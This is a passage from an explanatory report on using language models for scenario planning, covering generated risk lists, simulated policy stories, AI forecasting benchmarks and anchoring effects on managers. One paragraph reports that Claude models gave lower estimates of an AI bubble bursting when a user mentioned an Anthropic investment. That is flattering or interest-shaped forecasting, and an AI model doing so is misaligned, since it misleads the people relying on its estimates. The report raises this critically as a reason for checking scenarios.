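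Zhou and colleagues then gave risk lists to 11 teams of young chatbot users as the starting point for a Futures Wheel. Teams that received the models' risks listed 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for teams that received the practitioners' risks. Both groups averaged 5.2 in the first round, so the whole difference arose in the second and third. Teams that received the models' risks also listed more socioeconomic and environmental risks (5.6 per team, compared with 2.4) and slightly fewer about privacy and security.

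This is evidence against the view that reading a model's ideas always narrows what people think of next, but it is weak because there were only five or six teams of each kind and every team received a list. Teams without a list might have found more or fewer than either kind.

Researchers who estimate AI risks face a similar choice between people and simulations. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) considered replacing or supplementing human experts with simulated ones, partly because human experts are scarce and expensive. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts' estimates for a ransomware model varied less than human experts' estimates did. The simulated experts may have had good reason to agree, or their personas may have been too similar, as in the earlier study of simulated specialists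 on the future of the office. Until it is known which explanation is right, a policy team that wants to build scenarios around expert disagreement should get that disagreement from people.

### Testing regulation on generated stories

Models have also written short but complete stories about AI policy. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used GPT-4 in early 2024 to test Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires transparency about AI-generated content. They started from a list of 50 harms that generative AI might do to the news, grouped into ten themes. Kieslich and Diakopoulos had drawn up that list with Natali Helberger from scenarios written by people.

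At first, GPT-4 wrote ten stories on each of ten themes, with only the theme as a prompt. For well-being, nine of the ten involved mental harm and none involved physical harm. Addiction and damage to reputation each appeared in two. GPT-4 covered every harm on the list for only one of the ten themes.

Barnett and colleagues then named each of the 50 harms in the prompt, and GPT-4 depicted 39 of them adequately. Requests for stories about physical harm produced stories about anxiety and paranoia instead, and requests for discrimination never worked, perhaps because of content filters. Naming a missing category is good advice for planners, but it failed for about a fifth of the harms here, so someone has to check that each story contains the harm. Newer models may well do better.

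For each of the remaining harms, GPT-4 wrote three stories set in the United States in 2029 and rewrote each as if Article 50 were in force. When 234 people rated both versions on a scale from 1 to 5, the average severity was 0.38 points lower in the rewritten stories. The drop was significant for labour and political harms, among others, but not for education, security or social cohesion.

These ratings measure how people reacted to two stories, not what the law would do. In one story, a fabricated scandal forces a politician out of a race. In the rewritten version, a label marks the article as AI-generated and readers pay attention to the fact-checks. The law looks effective because GPT-4 wrote a story in which readers notice the label and act on it. A policymaker would need to find out whether real readers do the same. A useful set of scenarios would include one in which readers ignore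 the labels.

The successor study, *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026), tested combinations of measures that laypeople had suggested against three of the harms. The 31 measures for political manipulation alone allow 2³¹ combinations, or just over two billion. A genetic algorithm searched them by starting with random combinations, recombining the better ones and occasionally adding or dropping a measure. For each combination it tried, one model rewrote the stories and a second, standing in for lay raters, scored how severe and widespread the harm was. The algorithm weighed the improvement alongside experts' cost estimates and public support.

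The recommendations depended heavily on the weights. The algorithm recommended one or two measures when the weights were equal, but an average of 11 when only harm reduction counted. Two-thirds of the recommended combinations were unique. Barnett and colleagues suggest that this variety could be a starting point for deliberation.

But the algorithm tested every combination of policies for a given harm against the same three stories, which GPT-4 had written in 2024 and which averaged 342 words. The test could not capture the benefit of a measure that would matter only in a different future. The second model's severity scores correlated well with people's average scores, at 0.79, but individual raters in the larger of the two datasets hardly agreed with one another, which the comparison with averages hides. The researchers describe the method as a proof of concept and have not tried it with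 policymakers.

### Why AI is a difficult subject for models

Language models learn from a century of stories about thinking machines and from current writing about AI, much of it by people who want to sell it, restrict it or speed it up. Nobody seems to have measured how this mixture affects AI scenarios, and the available evidence is inconsistent. In the simulated Delphi study, a small OpenAI model treated wider adoption as desirable and never mentioned a threat to human survival. In the Futures Wheel pilot, another small OpenAI model produced almost only risks. The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast. Planners therefore cannot correct for the training text by assuming that models are always too hopeful or too gloomy about AI.

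Developers also have an interest in the scenarios their models generate, because a company that sells a model gains or loses from the regulations that a ministry might use the model to explore. Claude models gave lower estimates of the chance that an AI bubble would burst when the user mentioned an investment in Anthropic, which suggests that such an interest can show up in a forecast, whether or not anyone intended it.

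The agents' risk lists may contain an example, since several items treat slower adoption of AI as a harm, including "constrained innovation and reduced AI competitiveness" and the stalled deployment of AI for mental health. A campaigner for stricter rules might count some of these as benefits. The prompt's definition of systemic consequences began with international markets, and business reports often treat slow adoption as a problem, so these items are not evidence that OpenAI trained the model to defend its industry. Whatever the cause, a ministry that used the list unchanged would also be accepting that slower adoption is a harm.

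A team can check for this by asking who gains and who loses in each scenario. If AI companies prosper in every good future and strict rules appear only in the bad ones, the team should request a scenario in which strict rules work well and the model's developer shrinks. It should also send the same request to a competitor's model, or to an open model from a university or public institute, because their developers have different interests.

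Outdated knowledge causes more trouble here than in most fields because AI changes quickly. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest level of its FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, and the best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the level saturated.

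A model whose training text ended in the summer of 2025 would have learned that AI fails nearly all research-level mathematics problems. If a science ministry asked it for scenarios for 2030, it might present AI that solves such problems as its boldest scenario, although that has already happened. The scenarios could still score well on every measure of range, because those measures compare them with one another and not with the present.

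The problem also affects scenarios that people keep and reuse. The stories in the study of policy combinations were set five years after they were created, and more than two of those years had passed when the study appeared in June 2026. Before requesting scenarios, a planning team can ask the model to describe the current state of AI, correct that description from dated sources and include the corrected version in the request. The team should then check the finished scenarios for developments that have already happened. Up-to-date benchmark scores establish only the starting point, so the team still has to vary how quickly organisations adopt AI and how governments respond.

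### Published scenario sets as a comparison

No published study seems to have given a language model and a policy team the same brief for a complete set of scenarios about AI and compared the range of the results. Existing experiments compare lists of risks or collect ratings of a model's stories. Planners who want to compare a model's scenarios with human ones can use the sets that policy organisations have published.

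The UK Government Office for Science built its 2023 set of AI scenarios, the predecessor of *AI Scenarios 2030*, around five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries cooperate or compete. Each of the five scenarios combines different outcomes for these uncertainties. For example, AI displaces many workers in one scenario and falls short of expectations in another.

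The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also presents five scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). They differ mainly in how fast AI advances and who steers it. The five are a rapid take-off, an arms race, international diplomacy, dominance by a few large companies, and a plateau. Both organisations include a future in which progress falls short of expectations, but the British set focuses more on everyday effects such as unemployment.

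Readers of any such set should check whether it says if a language model helped and at which step. A model that proposed the five futures had far more influence on the range than one that only corrected the prose, but the finished text may look the same. Fröhling and colleagues published their prompts, model names and temperature setting, and a government office could do the same in a short appendix.

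A team could test its own model by requesting five AI scenarios and sorting them by the five uncertainties in the British set. If all five leave control of AI with the same few companies, the team could then request scenarios that vary who controls it. A close match with a published set would be less informative, because the model may have learned from that set. Scenarios that colleagues wrote before seeing any of the model's drafts would be a more independent comparison.

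## Putting probabilities on scenarios: what forecasting accuracy shows

Once the retailer's team has chosen its scenarios, a manager will probably ask how likely each one is. A language model can estimate this immediately, and the estimate may be good, since the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. But this accuracy doesn't show that the same model can be trusted to choose the scenarios. Forecasters estimate the probability of events that someone has already named, and a set of scenarios can fail because it leaves out the event that mattered.

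### How forecasters earn their scores

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of events, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two people answer the same ten yes-or-no questions about Poland, and five of the events happen. The cautious forecaster says 50% every time. The bold one says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. Both are calibrated, meaning events happen as often as their probabilities imply. But the cautious forecaster cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones and scores 0.25, while the bold one scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16.

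Forecasts that are well calibrated overall can still be biased on a particular subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

### How well models forecast now

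The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots, programs that forecast with language models. In the summer of 2026, the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 93% of the time, so the result is a statistical tie. A year earlier, the bots had been far behind.

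| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

A tie does not prove that the teams are equally skilled, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). While that contest was still running, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters and so is not a sceptic, described such results in *Tetlock Among the Machines* as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

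ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It converts Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), with an adjustment for question difficulty. Without that adjustment, the cautious forecaster in the example would score 50 and the bold one 60. Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and language models with no special tuning just over 61. A specialised system guides one or more models through a research process. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* explains that the leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news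 and combines the forecasts of several models.

The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters answered different questions, most recently in 2024, and the statistical adjustment that links the two groups becomes less reliable over time.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price in the question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculates how much that helps. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on these questions without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price itself. Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6) scored higher than that. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

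The baseline models lacked the specialised systems' research tools, so 51.5 understates how well a good system could forecast without a market price. The other half of the benchmark is better evidence of this, because its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. In provisional results from July 2026, 17 AI entries were ahead of the superforecasters on these questions. Models therefore forecast well when they have either a market price or a long record of similar cases. The retailer's team has neither for the question of whether Poles will rent their furniture in 2035.

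### Thirty ventures, ranked before the outcome

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tested judgements closer to business strategy, using 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek 3.2, saw two projects at a time and predicted which would raise more. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and its 870 comparisons produced a full ranking of the projects.

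A group of 346 managers experienced in evaluating business options received the same information. Three investors with MBAs also ranked all the projects, under supervision and without technology. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect prediction of the final order, and 0 means no relation to it. People scored between 0.04 and 0.45, while several models exceeded 0.60. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.74 and put about 79% of project pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60% for the strongest human forecaster.

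The models' advantage was statistically significant, but 30 projects on one website are a small sample. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval around 0.74 runs from about 0.51 to 0.87. Picking the best of many models after seeing the results also overstates that model's accuracy.

For scenario planning, the tournament's design matters more than its sample size, because the researchers supplied all 30 ventures and the models only had to rank them. An investor who wants to know what could disrupt the market also has to think of ventures that nobody has launched yet, and the tournament did not test whether models can do that.

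### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose Poland passes the buy-back law, which none of the ten questions in the earlier example mentioned. The two forecasters keep their scores of 0.25 and 0.16, although the law affects the retailer's plan more than all ten events together. The scores measure only accuracy, which is how good the probabilities are for the listed events. A forecaster can therefore score very well without having worked on coverage, which is how many of the important events are on the list.

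Tournament questions also resolve soon. The 297 questions Metaculus scored in its spring 2026 contest were about events due between January and May. Most things stay as they are over a few months, so a forecaster earns points by expecting little change. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, found in one of its evaluations that most of a model's wins came from correctly answering "no" when asked whether something would happen by a deadline. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders already considered the outcome nearly certain. Wack distrusted forecasters who earned their reputations in steady times, and a model that has learned to expect little change may be poorly suited to writing scenarios.

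*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) came closer to scenario work by having a model name the events itself. The system drew on trends from about 45,000 news articles and, in February 2024, produced 150 possible events on 15 topics. It then estimated each event's probability by averaging all the answers the model might have given, weighted by how likely it was to give them. Eight months later, the researchers checked which events had happened. On the 72 events kept for testing, the system's Brier score was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o asked directly.

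Even this test could not penalise omissions, because the score covers only events the system generated. The researchers could easily measure omissions by asking someone who had not seen the 150 events to list, say, the 20 most important developments of those eight months, then counting how many were among the 150. If five were, the system's coverage would be 25%, whatever its Brier score. A planning team could do the same with its old scenario sets.

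Researchers can study the skill of choosing forecasting questions separately from the skill of answering them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, 21 of them experts on AI and existential risk, to find the most informative questions about AI risk. The interviews produced more valuable questions than the usual methods did (p = 0.025). The institute treats this as initial evidence, but it fits the view that good forecasting begins with choosing the questions, which tournaments leave to their organisers.

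Accuracy and coverage may still be related. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites research by Heshmati and Csaszar in which business students who considered more factors better predicted the success of Kickstarter ventures. Perhaps a model that forecasts well also takes more possibilities into account. But the same paper cites an experiment in which using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a decision without necessarily making their predictions more accurate. Mode collapse is another reason for doubt, because a model that can assess a rental boom scenario when asked may still rarely generate one.

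### Conditional questions and distant years

Scenarios depend on conditional questions, such as whether furniture prices will rise if trade with Asia becomes more restricted, and whether households will rent if prices rise. Forecasters have much less of a record on such questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

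A correct conditional forecast can also mislead. The team might ask how likely Polish furniture sales are to rise if the company opens its stores. The company will open them mainly if the market already looks strong, so the probability should be high even if the stores do nothing for sales. The team needs to know the effect of the decision, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how well models handle the difference between a conditional forecast and a decision's effect. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see how the outcomes shift.

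Long-term forecasts pose another problem. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, lists superforecasters' imperfect fit with long-term questions among the obstacles to forecasting AI. Nobody can score a forecast for 2035 until 2035, and by then the model that made it will be obsolete. The model's record on questions that resolved within months is some evidence of its skill, but nobody knows how quickly its accuracy declines as the forecast period extends to ten years.

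Even a correct short-term probability needs converting before it applies to a longer scenario. If the buy-back law has a constant 5% chance of passing each year, the probability that it passes within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A planner who uses the one-year figure for a ten-year scenario understates the law's chance of passing by a factor of about eight.

### When forecasters share their errors

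A team that distrusts one model's probability can average the answers of several. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each model's error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n forecasts is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ten independent models, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to 0.1σ². If ρ is 0.8, a hypothetical value, it falls only to 0.82σ². The ten models then reduce the variance about as much as 1.2 independent ones would, and adding more models would hardly help.

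Shared information is one source of correlation. Dominus compared 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench with the market prices and found a correlation above 0.95 in 77 of them. The models may have copied the prices, or they may have reached similar answers independently. But if several systems rely on the market price, they will all be wrong whenever the market is wrong. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this argument about forecasts of US interest rates, in which superforecasters hardly reacted to news that contained no real signal from the central bank. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

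Evidence that combining models improves forecasts is mixed. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* cites earlier work in which a group of models rivalled elite human crowds, but in its own tournament, neither a group of models nor a mix of people and models beat the best single model. Cassi's leading system, however, combines several models. In the summer 2026 contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, far worse than the team of the best ten. Weak bots could explain that result even if the bots shared no errors, so it mainly shows that a larger team does not always forecast better.

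Models and people may share some errors. Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, by the end of the year. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that in November, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

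One such event does not discredit a forecaster, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, although Alexander notes that some experts do not think there is a problem. If the bias is real, a policy team that averaged forecasts from ten models and five superforecasters could still underestimate the probability of its scenario of rapid AI progress. Close agreement among the forecasts would also make the estimate look more reliable than it was.

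### Why detailed stories seem likelier than they are

Suppose that in one scenario Polish incomes rise, a large chain launches a rental service, landlords stop furnishing flats and parliament cuts the tax on leasing. If each event has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance that all four happen is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A reader who finds each event likely may well judge the whole scenario likely too, although it will probably not come true.

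The events in a good story are rarely independent. If the rise in incomes has an 80% chance, and each of three later events has a 95% chance given those before it, the story has a probability of 0.8 × 0.95³, or about 69%. This dependence makes a coherent story more likely than a random list of events. But the story can never be more likely than its least likely event, and each added detail either lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged.

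People often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In one of their experiments, a group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the break would occur. The second group gave higher probabilities, although every future with both events is also a future with the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine.

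Language models write the fluent causal detail that produces this illusion, and they can make the same error themselves. De Neufville observes that AI forecasters sometimes apply probability incorrectly. Soru and Marshall's system kept the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes from totaling more than 100%, but they left for future work a check that a specific event never gets a higher probability than a more general event it implies. The retailer's team can run that check by hand if it asks for the probability of the whole story in one conversation and of each event in separate ones, then rejects the estimates if the story gets a higher probability than any of its events.

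Writing stories may still help a model forecast. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future When It Tells Stories Set in the Future About the Past* (2024), Pham and Cunningham asked GPT-4 about events of 2022, which its training data was not supposed to cover. It predicted the winners of major Academy Awards more accurately when it wrote scenes in which characters looked back on the event than when it answered directly. However, the events had already happened when the experiment ran, so some later information could have reached the model, and picking a winner from five nominees is a much narrower task than predicting the future of a market. The result therefore does not justify treating the share of scenario drafts that describe an outcome as the probability of that outcome. If 78% of a team's drafts describe steady growth in the Polish economy, that share may reflect the model's post-training more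 than the economy's prospects.

Comparing the probabilities of whole narratives also favors vague ones. A scenario with two events will usually be more likely than one with ten, even if the longer one describes a more important future. The team can avoid this by assigning probabilities to combinations of driver values, such as "incomes rise and households rent", and treating the rest of each story as illustration. Its set includes only four of the eight possible combinations, so their probabilities should normally add up to less than 100%. Telling a model to make them add up to 100% would mean assuming that the other four cannot happen.

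### What an accurate forecaster can add

De Neufville argues that a single probability is of little use to decision makers, who need to know why something might happen and what would make it more or less likely. Convening people to examine many alternatives is often too slow and expensive, but AI can do it quickly. De Neufville estimates that a language model does a week's worth of research in half an hour, and cites a system that read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. On this view, accurate forecasts make a wide set of scenarios more practical, because a team can examine more of them before choosing a few.

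The case for using a model's probabilities is strongest after people have established the range of scenarios. An accurate model can then screen each scenario for implausible steps. If it gives a 1% chance that landlords will stop furnishing flats by 2028, the team should look at that step first. The deadline may be too early, or the law may require furnished flats, and a small change could make the scenario plausible. If the model instead did not account for a pilot scheme in Kraków, the team has found a gap in the model's information.

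Forecasts can also rank warning signs, the early events that suggest which scenario is unfolding. A useful sign is much more likely in one future than in the others. Suppose the team gives the rental future a 10% chance, and a bank then starts to finance furniture leases, which is three times as likely if that future is coming as if it is not. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 25%. A sign that is equally likely either way would leave the probability at 10%, so the team doesn't need to watch for it.

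A model can repeat this calculation every week for dozens of signs, which no committee would do. But the factor of three is a ratio of two conditional probabilities, which models have a weaker record of estimating. The team should check how much the result changes with a factor of two or five, which would give 18% or 36%. Speed also makes it easy to overlook what is lost when people are left out. Harford points out that a scenario exercise is valuable partly because it makes experts and decision makers think through the uncertainties together, and a weekly table of probabilities does not replace that.

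### When a probability removes a scenario too early

Suppose the model gives steady growth a 60% chance, a recession 20%, renting 10%, the buy-back law 5% and everything else 5%. A busy manager may drop every scenario below 10%. But how useful a scenario is depends on what the company would do differently because of it. If the law would cost the retailer €60 million, and redesigning its warehouses now for €2 million would avoid that loss, the redesign pays off on average whenever the law's probability is above 2/60, or about 3.3%. At 5% the redesign is worth doing, but the company would not consider it if the manager had already dropped the scenario.

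Applying the threshold to one scenario at a time can hide the combined risk. If a team drops six independent futures with a 5% chance each, the probability that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A model's 5% estimate for a future that rarely appears in its training data could also easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is enough to reverse the decision on the warehouses, and managers may trust the estimate more than they should.

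Sometimes a low probability is a good reason to drop a scenario. If the redesign cost €10 million instead of €2 million, it would be justified on average only if the law's probability were at least about 17%. At 5%, the team could reasonably drop the scenario, provided the company could survive the loss. It could also drop a scenario that wouldn't change its decision at any probability. These judgements depend on the consequences as well as the odds, so the team should test its plan against every scenario before asking the model for probabilities. It can then use the probabilities to decide how much to spend on each precaution.

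## Presenting AI scenarios to planners: anchoring, ownership and shared ideas

The retailer's team has chosen its scenarios and given some of them probabilities, but the managers who will decide on the Polish stores have not read any yet. Even a varied set could narrow the managers' thinking if they accept its numbers, copy its plots or stop checking its facts. The scenarios could also introduce futures that none of them would have considered, so the team has to decide when and how to present the set.

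### Anchoring, fixation and automation bias

Anchoring affects estimates. A manager who reads that the rental future has a 60% chance will probably give a higher figure than one who reads 20%, even if both managers distrust the number. Psychologists measure this pull with an anchoring index, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) attributes to work by Jacowitz and Kahneman in 1995. Some people see a high number and others a low one, and

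index = (typical answer after the high number − typical answer after the low number) / (high number − low number)

If managers who saw 20% answer 32%, and those who saw 60% answer 50%, the index is (50 − 32)/(60 − 20) = 0.45. The two groups' answers are 45% as far apart as the numbers they saw. An index of 0 would mean the numbers had no effect.

Researchers use several versions of the index, so results from different papers may not be comparable. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), which tests models for anchoring, uses logarithms, so its index compares ratios instead of differences. With that version, the managers would score ln(50/32)/ln(60/20), or about 0.41.

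A high index can be reasonable, since an accurate forecaster's estimate is evidence. The same paper therefore calculates the index for an informative number and for an irrelevant one, and subtracts the second from the first. The retailer could make this comparison by showing other managers a number that a colleague openly drew from a hat. If the index were 0.45 for the model's estimate and 0.30 for the number from the hat, most of the estimate's pull would have nothing to do with evidence.

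*Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026) describes fixation, the tendency of designers who see an example solution to reproduce its features even when encouraged not to. It cites an experiment in which designers who saw AI-generated images produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than a comparison group. Similarly, a manager who reads about young tenants renting sofas might propose students renting desks and never think of the buy-back law. But *Inkspire* (2025), a study of an AI sketching tool, describes the experiments on generative AI and fixation as contradictory. It also mentions earlier research in which realistic images caused more fixation than rough sketches. If the same is true of text, managers would think more freely after reading a half-page outline than a polished story with a catchy title.

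Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it, even when there is evidence against it. Researchers have observed it in aviation, medicine and military operations. A manager who accepts a scenario's false statement about Polish tenancy law may show automation bias even if the scenario contains no numbers and inspires no further ideas.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment that 1,364 people completed. Those who saw both a model's answers and its stated confidence became substantially more confident. Seeing model output may also have led people to answer faster as the rounds went on. Both effects fit automation bias, but people who receive a good answer also have less to work out and more reason to be confident. In the experiment on human and AI advice described earlier, neither kind of advice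 raised confidence significantly.

The three effects need different precautions. Hiding the probabilities until managers have written down their own reduces anchoring but leaves the legal error in place, and having a lawyer correct that error does not reduce fixation.

### Whether it helps to think first

The order in which people receive information can change how strongly a number anchors them. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), 289 people each made eight numerical estimates. The anchor came before the background information in half the design and after it in the other half. The anchoring score is the estimate's distance from the anchor divided by the true value's distance from the anchor, so a lower score means stronger anchoring. The score averaged 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came second. *Bias by Necessity* reports this difference as 0.52 standard deviations,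 but its means and spreads imply about 0.8.

Those anchors did not come from a language model, and nobody seems to have calculated an anchoring index for planners who read a model's scenarios. The result still gives the retailer a reason to let managers study the Polish market before they see the model's probabilities.

*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) comes closest to testing whether it helps to think before using a model. Participants wrote an initial idea and then refined it with a model that led the work, offered suggestions or asked questions. The refined ideas were less varied than the initial ones when the model led or offered suggestions, but not when it asked questions. This comparison was exploratory, and because everyone wrote an idea first, it cannot show how much doing so helps. It does suggest that writing an idea first is not enough to preserve variety if a model then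 takes over. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely varied the stage at which people contribute.

Some evidence supports leaving the choice of problem to people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ways of generating product ideas with GPT-4o. People working without AI had the most varied ideas, and the second most varied came from having a person identify the problem and the model propose a solution. For scenarios, the equivalent would be for managers to choose the changes that matter and for the model to work out the consequences. Lennart Meincke, a researcher at the Wharton business school, similarly suggests in Knowledge at Wharton that teams start with human ideas and then try several models.

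The retailer can try this with little effort. Before the meeting, each manager spends 20 minutes alone writing three futures that would change the Polish plan, with a rough probability for each. After reading the model's set, the managers write a second list. New futures on the second list show that the set widened their thinking. If a manager drops a future from the first list and cannot explain why, the set may have displaced it. The team could learn more by having a random half of the managers read the scenarios before writing anything, although a dozen managers are too few for a precise comparison.

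### An experiment on strategic judgement

*AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, published in *Strategy Science*, measured how a language model affects the thinking of people with experience making business decisions. The 348 participants, recruited online, watched pitch videos for two startups. One sold a water-filter bottle and succeeded, and the other sold a charging and storage device for power sockets and failed. Participants listed the pros and cons of each startup and chose the one they expected to do better. The two-by-two design varied whether they had a GPT-4o chatbot and whether they were limited to three minutes per startup.

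The researchers sorted the pros and cons into ten categories, such as costs, market size and value to customers. Breadth was the number of categories a person covered for each startup, and depth was the average number of points per category. Consensus was how close a person's list was to the average list, with scores nearer zero meaning closer agreement.

| Measure | No limit, no model | No limit, with model | Time limit, no model | Time limit, with model |
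|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 4.10 | 9.42 | 3.23 | 4.15 |
| Depth | 2.39 | 1.59 | 2.43 | 1.48 |
| Consensus | −1.01 | −2.00 | −0.87 | −1.23 |
| Chose the successful startup | 62% | 66% | 54% | 65% |
| Information overload | 1.59 | 2.36 | 2.36 | 3.46 |
| Sense of ownership | 5.59 | 4.96 | 5.16 | 4.45 |

With unlimited time, people who had the model covered more than twice as many categories. The share of their points about matters other than customers, such as competitors and funding, rose from 17% to 42%. This suggests that reading a model's output does not always narrow what a person considers. But with three minutes per startup, the model added less than one category on average, and people who had both the model and the time limit felt the most time pressure. A manager who first sees the scenarios halfway through a meeting may therefore gain little from them.

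The gain in breadth is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had told the chatbot to organise its pros and cons by the same kind of strategic categories they used to measure breadth. Participants could therefore score well by copying its list. They also remembered fewer of their own points when they used the chatbot, and the paper warns managers about shallow "copy-and-paste representations".

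Although consensus fell, people with the model did not necessarily disagree more with one another. The experiment compared each list with the average of all participants, including those without the model, so those with the model could have moved away from that average together. Longer lists also tend to be further from the average, and breadth and consensus had a correlation of −0.80.

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The approximate 95% interval for the model's effect runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 18 without the time limit, and from a loss of 4 to a gain of 25 with it. All of these figures also come from one pair of startups. A model that happened to describe the water bottle favourably would have seemed to improve accuracy, even though its advice might have been wrong for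 another pair.

The task resembles scenario planning because people had to decide which factors would determine a strategic outcome, and a model offered them factors they had missed. But they worked alone for a few minutes and chose between two ventures that already existed, and their choice could be right or wrong. Planners usually work in groups on futures that are years away. The categories were reasons for success or failure, not different futures, so a person could cover all ten and still imagine only one course of events. For scenarios, the loss of ownership matters more than the null result on accuracy, because managers have to act on scenarios they did not write. NASA's leaders in Houston, for example, rejected a set of scenarios that outsiders had written for them.

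### Workshops that participants found useful

Groups that work with a model's scenarios have generally reported good experiences. *The Time Machine* (Ferrer i Picó, Catta-Preta et al., 2025) describes a tool built on GPT-4 for people with little experience of scenario planning. Users propose a hypothesis about the future and choose up to four trends from a deck of 80 cards, and the tool turns these into a story with a list of challenges. In six workshops, 222 participants in 38 groups used it to create 198 scenarios, mostly about health, inequality and resource management.

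After each scenario, participants answered yes or no to whether it had generated debate and whether it had contributed new ideas. Depending on the workshop, 47% to 94% of the answers about debate were positive, as were 50% to 100% of those about new ideas. The 100% figure came from a workshop of 28 health professionals, who had asked what would happen if they introduced a particular policy or service. The type of question may not explain this result, because that workshop produced only 11 scenarios and the groups, topics and tool also changed between workshops.

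The study had no comparison group working without the tool. Nobody compared the 198 scenarios with one another either, although a scenario that gives one group a new idea can also give every other group the same idea. Some participants noticed that the stories were too optimistic about technology. Ferrer i Picó and colleagues added a setting for the level of optimism, with mixed results.

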